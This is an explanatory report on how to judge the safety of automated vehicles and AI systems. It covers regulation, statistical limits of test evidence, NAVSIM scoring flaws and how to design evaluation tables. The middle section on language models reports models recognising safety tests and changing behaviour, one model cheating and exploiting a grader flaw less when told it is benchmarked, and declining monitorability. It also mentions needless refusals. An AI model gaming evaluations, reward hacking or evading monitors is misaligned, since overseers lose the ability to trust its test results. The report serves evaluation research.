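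The UK Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. It is a higher standard than the average driver, the benchmark used for Waymo's crash record. Britain's Law Commissions had also considered requiring vehicles to match a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or only to be better than the average driver. In a later consultation, 56% of respondents supported "careful and competent" and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted that the cars could meet it.

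The Act's standard is an outcome, but the draft principles of June 2026 express it as behaviours, including obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards and acting in ways that other road users understand. The government rejected a numerical target for reasons that match the 3/*n* problem. Britain has too few automated cars to produce statistically significant results soon, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise. The government also found local crash data unreliable in places.

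This approach assumes that cars that drive carefully in tests will together have a low crash rate. That is plausible, but it needs to be checked against crashes once the cars are in service, which is what the Act's yearly monitoring is meant to do. British examiners are adapting their framework for human driving tests to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar assessment, in which a careful and competent driver is someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

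Two of the draft principles, on which consultation closed on 9 September 2026, bear on the choice between fidelity and outcomes. Under one, developers should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a better average safety outcome would not justify a disproportionate new danger to children. Under the other, human data used to show that a car is safe should come from drivers who represent unimpaired, attentive people in Great Britain who obey traffic rules. Logs full of speeding would therefore be a poor reference, however closely a planner matched them.

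The UN regulation is not yet in force. A UN forum approved the text in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Its outcome standard is deliberately general. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance would let a manufacturer compare its system with a reference driver, list the behaviours of a good driver, or combine the two, with no approach presumed better. The requirements for process are stricter. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the centre of a parallel draft for a global technical regulation. A safety case is a structured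 argument, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities can question whether a simulation is credible and demand further tests. Two manufacturers could therefore gain approval with different kinds of evidence, and the soundness of each approval depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge that evidence.

The United States is moving more slowly. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a consultation on updating its voluntary guidance, with comments due by July 2027. Possible topics include safety cases and what an automated car must be able to do.

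The EU rule comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests a criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a third of the human rate used above.

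By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a vehicle meets this figure would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need five and a half years. For most uses, manufacturers may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The suggested figure is therefore a target for the safety argument, and road tests before approval cannot confirm it.

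*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a European Commission amendment, began to lift the registration limit, first for cars that park themselves. It caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with anything in or crossing their path. This absolute standard is realistic at parking speed, where a car can stop almost at once, and examiners can test it directly.

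### What justifies releasing a language model

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing the model's tests and the reasons for releasing it. One common argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause some severe harm. Another is that the model will refuse harmful requests, or that safeguards around it will block them. Both arguments rely mainly on outcome evidence, such as the share of dangerous requests that receive a harmful answer, and very little on how closely the model's answers match human-written ones.

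OpenAI checks its models' behaviour in four ways, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). It runs fixed tests, monitors models during training, monitors their use by its own staff, and has automated agents search for misbehaviour. Use by staff is the closest equivalent to test miles, because the tasks are real.

The 3/*n* rule applies here too. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 dangerous requests, its rate of harmful answers to such requests is probably below 0.1%. If a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1% are dangerous, a rate just under that bound would still mean almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. Developers can write test requests far more cheaply than they can drive miles, so a test of 3 million requests is possible, but it is harder to make them resemble what people will ask.

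### When a model recognises the test

A clean test result is evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way in both. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI. A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators hope to see.

In the worst case, a test that the model recognises carries no information about its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer in 3,000 tests but recognises 96% of them as tests. Only the other 120 results would then count, and the upper bound on its harm rate would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. The true loss is probably smaller, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. How much smaller depends on whether recognition changes the model's behaviour.

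One recent model seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) describes putting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

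Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models across most of peralice's benchmark, averaging about 10% compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flaw in the grader on an ordinary programming task. Anyone who saw only the benchmark results might have concluded that cheating was nearly solved. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

The OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six made the right decision less often in the tests. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

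An experiment supported that explanation. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the rate substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. Test recognition can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, so a developer cannot correct for it by assuming the true harm rate is higher.

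Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that their recognition of tests rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models. Measuring fidelity instead would not avoid the problem, because a model that recognises a test could imitate careful people until the test ends.

Developers can compensate by watching models in use. Many have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop the agent before harm occurs. But this safeguard is weakening too, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on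 are declining in new models, some faster than the researchers expected. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between tests and real use directly. Like the crash record of a driverless fleet, those data become plentiful only after people start to rely on the system.

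## How to design tests that show the disagreement

A regulator who judges by outcomes first and then reviews departures from human behaviour needs fidelity and safety scores for the same cases. Most published evaluations give one average for each, which hides the cases where the two conflict. An evaluator who already computes both scores can fix this with almost no extra work by publishing them case by case. The other steps take more work, and driving has the best-developed tools for them.

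### Publish a joint table

Before the test, the evaluator defines "close" and "unsafe". "Close" might mean within 2 m of the recorded human path for four seconds, and "unsafe" might mean any collision, road departure or broken traffic rule. Setting both definitions in advance stops a developer from choosing ones that favor its own system. Each scene then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the system stayed close to the human path and whether an unsafe event occurred. In this invented example, the evaluator tests two systems on the same 1,000 scenes.

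| | Close and safe | Close but unsafe | Distant but safe | Distant and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 930 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| System B | 850 | 5 | 140 | 5 |

System A stays close to the human path in 95% of scenes and B in 85.5%, but A is unsafe in 3% and B in only 1%. These percentages show that the two metrics rank the systems in opposite order, but not how many of A's failures happen while it is close to the human path. Of A's 1,000 scenes, 950 are close and 30 are unsafe, so between 0 and 30 could be both. If none were both, a check on distance from the human path would have flagged every failure. In this example 20 are both, so the check would have missed 20 of the 30 failures.

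Developers also leave out information when they publish only the averages of the NAVSIM score's parts. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that the benchmark multiplies the parts within each scene before averaging, so multiplying the averages does not reproduce the score. If 10% of plans collide and 10% leave the road, between 80% and 90% do neither, depending on how often the same plan does both.

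The joint table also shows that both systems are unsafe more often when they depart far from the human path. A is unsafe in 2.1% of its close scenes and 20% of its distant ones, and B in 0.6% and 3.4%. A large departure is therefore a good reason to examine a scene. But closeness to the human path is a poor reason to prefer A, because A is unsafe more often than B in both groups.

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, so the evaluator should repeat the count with a stricter and a looser one. If a modest change reverses the order of the two systems, the table doesn't support a ranking. *NAVSIM* reports a comparable check on its weights, in which equal weights left the top three entries in its challenge unchanged.

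### Choose which scenes people review

People should watch all 25 close but unsafe scenes, because each can have one of three causes that need different repairs. The human driver may have done the same dangerous thing, so the developer should clean the training data. A small departure from what the human did may have made the plan unsafe, as when the plan failed to move over for the cyclist, so the policy needs more training on such moments. Or a faulty map or label may have caused the scorer to mark a safe plan as unsafe.

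The 180 distant but safe scenes could change the ranking. Many will show a reasonable alternative, such as waiting where the human overtook. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang et al., 2026) gives such alternatives as one reason to train planners on more than the single recorded path. Other scenes will show a car that never starts moving, or a danger that no rule covers, like many of the threats annotators marked in Waymo's scenes. If reviewers found a real danger in 21 of B's 140 scenes and none in A's, B would have 31 unsafe scenes and A would have 30.

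The 15 distant and unsafe scenes are less urgent for this purpose because both scores already flag them. Developers will still want to know their causes.

That leaves 1,780 close and safe scenes, which are too many to watch in full, but reviewers can sample them at random. Suppose they watch 50 of A's 930 and find nothing wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 6% of the 930 could still be dangerous, which is more than 50 scenes and more than all of A's recorded failures. If they watched 300 and found nothing wrong, the limit would fall to about nine scenes.

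At five minutes a scene, two reviewers could each judge the 220 scenes outside the close and safe group in about 18 hours. One reviewer would need another 50 hours to check 300 close and safe scenes from each system. Reviewers should not know which system they are watching, and the evaluator should publish how often the two reviewers agree.

### Score the human by the same rules

Running the human's own path through the safety rules identifies unsafe demonstrations and can expose a faulty scorer. It also shows where the rules are too strict. The extended NAVSIM score handles such cases with the filter mentioned earlier, known as the human-reference filter. For each rule *m*, let *a*<sub>m</sub> be the planner's score and *h*<sub>m</sub> the human's score in the same scene. The benchmark then uses

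$$\mathrm{filter}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_m = 0 \\ a_m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the human driver fails a rule completely in a scene, the filter passes every planner on that rule. This removes false alarms caused by bad labels or by rules that don't fit the situation. This is useful because annotators who reviewed moments when human drivers scored badly found about 85% of the driving acceptable.

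The drawback is that the filter hides violations the planner shares with the human driver. If both run a red light, the planner's score for that scene can go from zero to full marks. In the joint table, the scene then moves from "close but unsafe" to "close and safe", which removes scenes from the group the test is mainly meant to show. Cao and colleagues, who introduced the filter, warn that it could hide important failures because human driving isn't always safe.

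*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that human drivers failed at least one rule in 12,576 of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes, or 12.2%. Most of these failures were mild. In 9,982 scenes the driver failed lane keeping, which happens when the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside a junction. Lane keeping has 2 of the 16 points in the weighted part of the score, so forgiving a failure adds at most 0.125 to a scene's score. Traffic-light violations matter more because the traffic-light result multiplies the whole score. The scorer recorded a human traffic-light violation in 2,156 scenes and a human collision in only 10.

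When the human driver breaks a rule, the filter cancels that rule for every candidate path in the scene, including paths that break it in a different way. Guo and colleagues compared the human paths with a fixed list of 16,384 candidate paths. In the scenes where the filter cancelled lane keeping, the human's greatest distance from the route centre was typically 1.4 m. The excused candidates typically strayed 6.1 m, and 85% of them strayed further than the human. A small human deviation can clearly excuse a much larger one, although a competent planner would never choose many of these paths, and about two thirds would still score zero for leaving the drivable area.

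The filter can also hide a broken scorer. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a software set-up in which a numerical error sent simulated cars kilometres off the road. The error affected the human path too, so the filter cancelled nearly all the resulting road and lane violations. A program that drove straight ahead and ignored all other traffic scored 79.6, above the human's 74.0. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the program scored 13.3 and the human 88.9. They don't know how many published results the error affected, because papers rarely list their software versions.

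Wei and colleagues still see a use for the filter, partly because the human scored almost zero without it. But Guo and colleagues note that the unfiltered runs contained the numerical error, so they provide little evidence of how strict the unfiltered rules would be in a working scorer.

The calculation that combines the filtered parts into the total score has also changed. *WA-JEPA* (2026) lists six planners with scores from before and after a correction to it. Their scores rose by 2.0 to 3.8 points, and two of the planners swapped ranks.

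Evaluators can keep most of the filter's benefit by publishing the score with and without it, along with the number of failures the filter cancelled under each rule. Where the human also failed, "not judged" is a more accurate entry than "passed", and a reviewer can decide the case. Including a deliberately bad driver, such as one that cannot see traffic, takes little extra work and exposes a problem with the test if that driver outranks the human.

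### Start from places the system gets itself into

A recorded drive contains only situations that a human reached, so it can't show how a policy recovers from its own mistakes. To test recovery, an evaluator can let each system drive in simulation, save situations at intervals, and then start every system from all the saved situations. Because every system faces the same situations, the evaluator can distinguish a system that handles trouble badly from one that gets into trouble more often. This test requires a closed-loop simulator, and the results depend on the simulator's quality. Most of the saved situations also have no human path to compare against, so imitation fidelity can't be measured there unless a person drives on from them.

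Small disturbances take less effort to add, and the evaluator should try several kinds. In the right-angle turns, rotating the car by 4 degrees caused many failures, while moving it 5 cm sideways caused almost none.

Pseudo-simulation, as Cao and colleagues call NAVSIM's two-stage test, is a middle course between a single recorded scene and a full simulation. The artificial views in its second stage start up to 2 m to either side of the place the human had reached, at half-metre intervals, and 5 m apart along the road. The final score is

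$$S = s_1 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the score of the first plan, *s*<sub>2,*i*</sub> the score of the plan made from view *i*, and *d*<sub>i</sub> the distance from that view to the place where the first plan ended. With the default σ² of 0.1 and distances in metres, a view half a metre away has 29% of the weight of one at the exact end point, and a view a metre away has less than 1%. A planner that drifts left is therefore tested mainly on whether it can recover from the left.

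Preparing the views in advance reduces the number of times the planner has to run. Each scene needs 13 runs on average, compared with 80 for an eight-second drive in the nuPlan simulator. The test's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop scores when it used all the views, and still above 0.85 when it used a quarter of them. Preparing the views takes one to two hours of computing per scene, but the same views can be used to test every later planner.

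Artificial images could confuse a planner, so Cao and colleagues tested one trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on real views and 61.0 on artificial views from the same positions, but 44.2 on artificial views from displaced positions. Image quality therefore seems to explain little of the drop. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because *WA-JEPA* reports that the human-reference filter does not apply to the artificial scenes.

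Pseudo-simulation tests recovery only from mild trouble, because its developers removed starting points that already involved a collision, a road departure or another serious violation. They also don't claim that its scores predict safety on real roads.

### Report each kind of failure separately

System A's 30 unsafe scenes could be 28 kerb scrapes and two collisions, while B's ten could all be collisions with pedestrians. B would then be more dangerous despite its lower total. Evaluators should therefore list failures by kind and, where possible, by severity, such as impact speed. Each kind will have few cases, so its rate will be less certain than the overall rate.

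Rare hazards may need their own test. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used AI to edit hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a suddenly emerging pedestrian, into recorded scenes. It started from 850 scenes and kept 3,181 edited versions, each with one kind of hazard. It checked whether each planned path entered the danger area. Because the recorded human path may run through the added hazard, the study did not use it as a reference. It compared each planner's path before and after the edit to see whether the planner responded to the hazard at all.

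The seven planners entered the danger area in 78 to 92% of the edited versions. Results also varied by type of hazard. DrivoR, for example, scored 8.3 out of 100 for keeping enough clearance in scenes with damaged road surfaces, but 2.6 in scenes with narrow gaps and overtaking. These are open-loop plans made from edited images, so the rates don't measure how often the cars would crash. A manual check of 168 edited scenes found 163 acceptable.

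### Keep some outcome measures back

A score that a developer has trained on is no longer an independent check. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is common to use the NAVSIM scores directly as rewards. Ang and colleagues' planner, for instance, learns to predict the parts of the first NAVSIM score and then drives the path with the highest predicted total. Its score of 94.5, close to the human's, shows that this works, but a different measure is needed to test whether the planner is also safe in other respects.

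The human-reference filter has also been applied to training labels. GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses among the 16,384 candidate paths, was trained on labels that marked every candidate as passing any rule that the human had failed. Guo and colleagues restored the original marks and trained the released planner a little further. In scenes where the human had failed a rule, the retrained planner's unfiltered lane-keeping score was 2.5 to 3.5 points higher than with the filtered labels, but its successive plans were less consistent with each other. The two versions were indistinguishable on the overall extended score, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed both effects.

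DrivoR's high rank on one outcome test did not carry over to another, which shows why an outside test is useful. In March 2026 it had the best score on NAVSIM's hard public test among the listed planners that work from sensors. Among the seven planners in *ExceptionDrive*, it entered the danger area most often, in 92% of scenes, and changed its path least when a hazard appeared. Unfamiliar cameras or unnatural edits may explain part of this, since the edited scenes come from nuScenes, not NAVSIM's data.

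An evaluator could hold back a whole category of failure, a whole city, or a second simulator, and not use it for training or for choosing between versions. Developers then lose information that could have helped them improve the system. The held-back test also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn a little more about what it contains from each published result.

### Compare like with like, and give the uncertainty

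Fidelity can predict safety among some systems but not others. Within one design, training on more data often improves both scores, so they may correlate only because of the amount of data, as they did for Cowling's robot policies. To check, a developer can train several copies on each amount of data and compare copies trained on the same amount. Testing four amounts with five copies each takes 20 training runs for a single design, which few groups can afford for a large model.

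Comparisons between types of planner need a separate figure from comparisons between versions of one planner. The 83 planners behind the pseudo-simulation result came from only five basic types. In a pool like that, a high correlation can come largely from differences between the types, and a developer comparing two versions of one planner may find the score much less useful.

Rates of rare failures also need confidence intervals. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe scenes is about 2.0 to 4.3% for A and 0.5 to 1.8% for B. Testing both systems on the same scenes strengthens the comparison further. Suppose they never fail on the same scene, so exactly one system fails in each of 40 scenes. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about once in 450 tests.

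That calculation treats the scenes as independent, which they seldom are. If most of A's failures came from one rainy drive, the 30 scenes would provide about as much evidence as a single drive. Wei and colleagues account for this by resampling whole drives. They drew 136 drives at random, with repeats, from the 136 that make up NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, then recalculated the gap between two systems. They did this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Halving its width takes about four times as many drives.

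### Adapting the procedure to robot arms and language models

For a robot arm, "close" can mean a small action error while the arm grasps or places something, and "unsafe" can mean too much force, a spill or a collision. The table needs a third entry for whether the arm completed the task, because an arm that never starts moving would count as safe. Evaluators should begin some trials with the arm at rest for longer than in any demonstration, some with an object slightly out of place, and some from a position where an earlier attempt went wrong. Replaying the demonstrations on the arm with a force sensor would show whether the human teacher pressed too hard. The person scoring the trials should not know which policy is running. At two minutes a trial, 200 trials take nearly seven hours, and if none causes damage, the true damage rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

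A language-model assistant's answer is close if it agrees in meaning with an expert's reference answer, and unsafe if it could harm someone who followed it. Experts should read every close but unsafe answer, because this group would include a medical summary with one wrong "not" if the closeness measure missed the error. Distant but safe answers will include both good alternatives and needless refusals, which evaluators should count separately.

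The automated judge should also grade the reference answers. Researchers would have immediately found the fault in the judge that flagged one-letter replies as harmful if they had run it on the one-letter reference answers in the training data. To test recovery, evaluators can continue conversations from the model's own earlier replies, including its mistakes. They can also reword requests slightly to see whether the answer changes. They should keep one set of requests and one judge away from the developers. Because models can recognise tests, evaluators should also fill in the same table for a sample of real conversations, which requires users' consent or careful removal of personal details.
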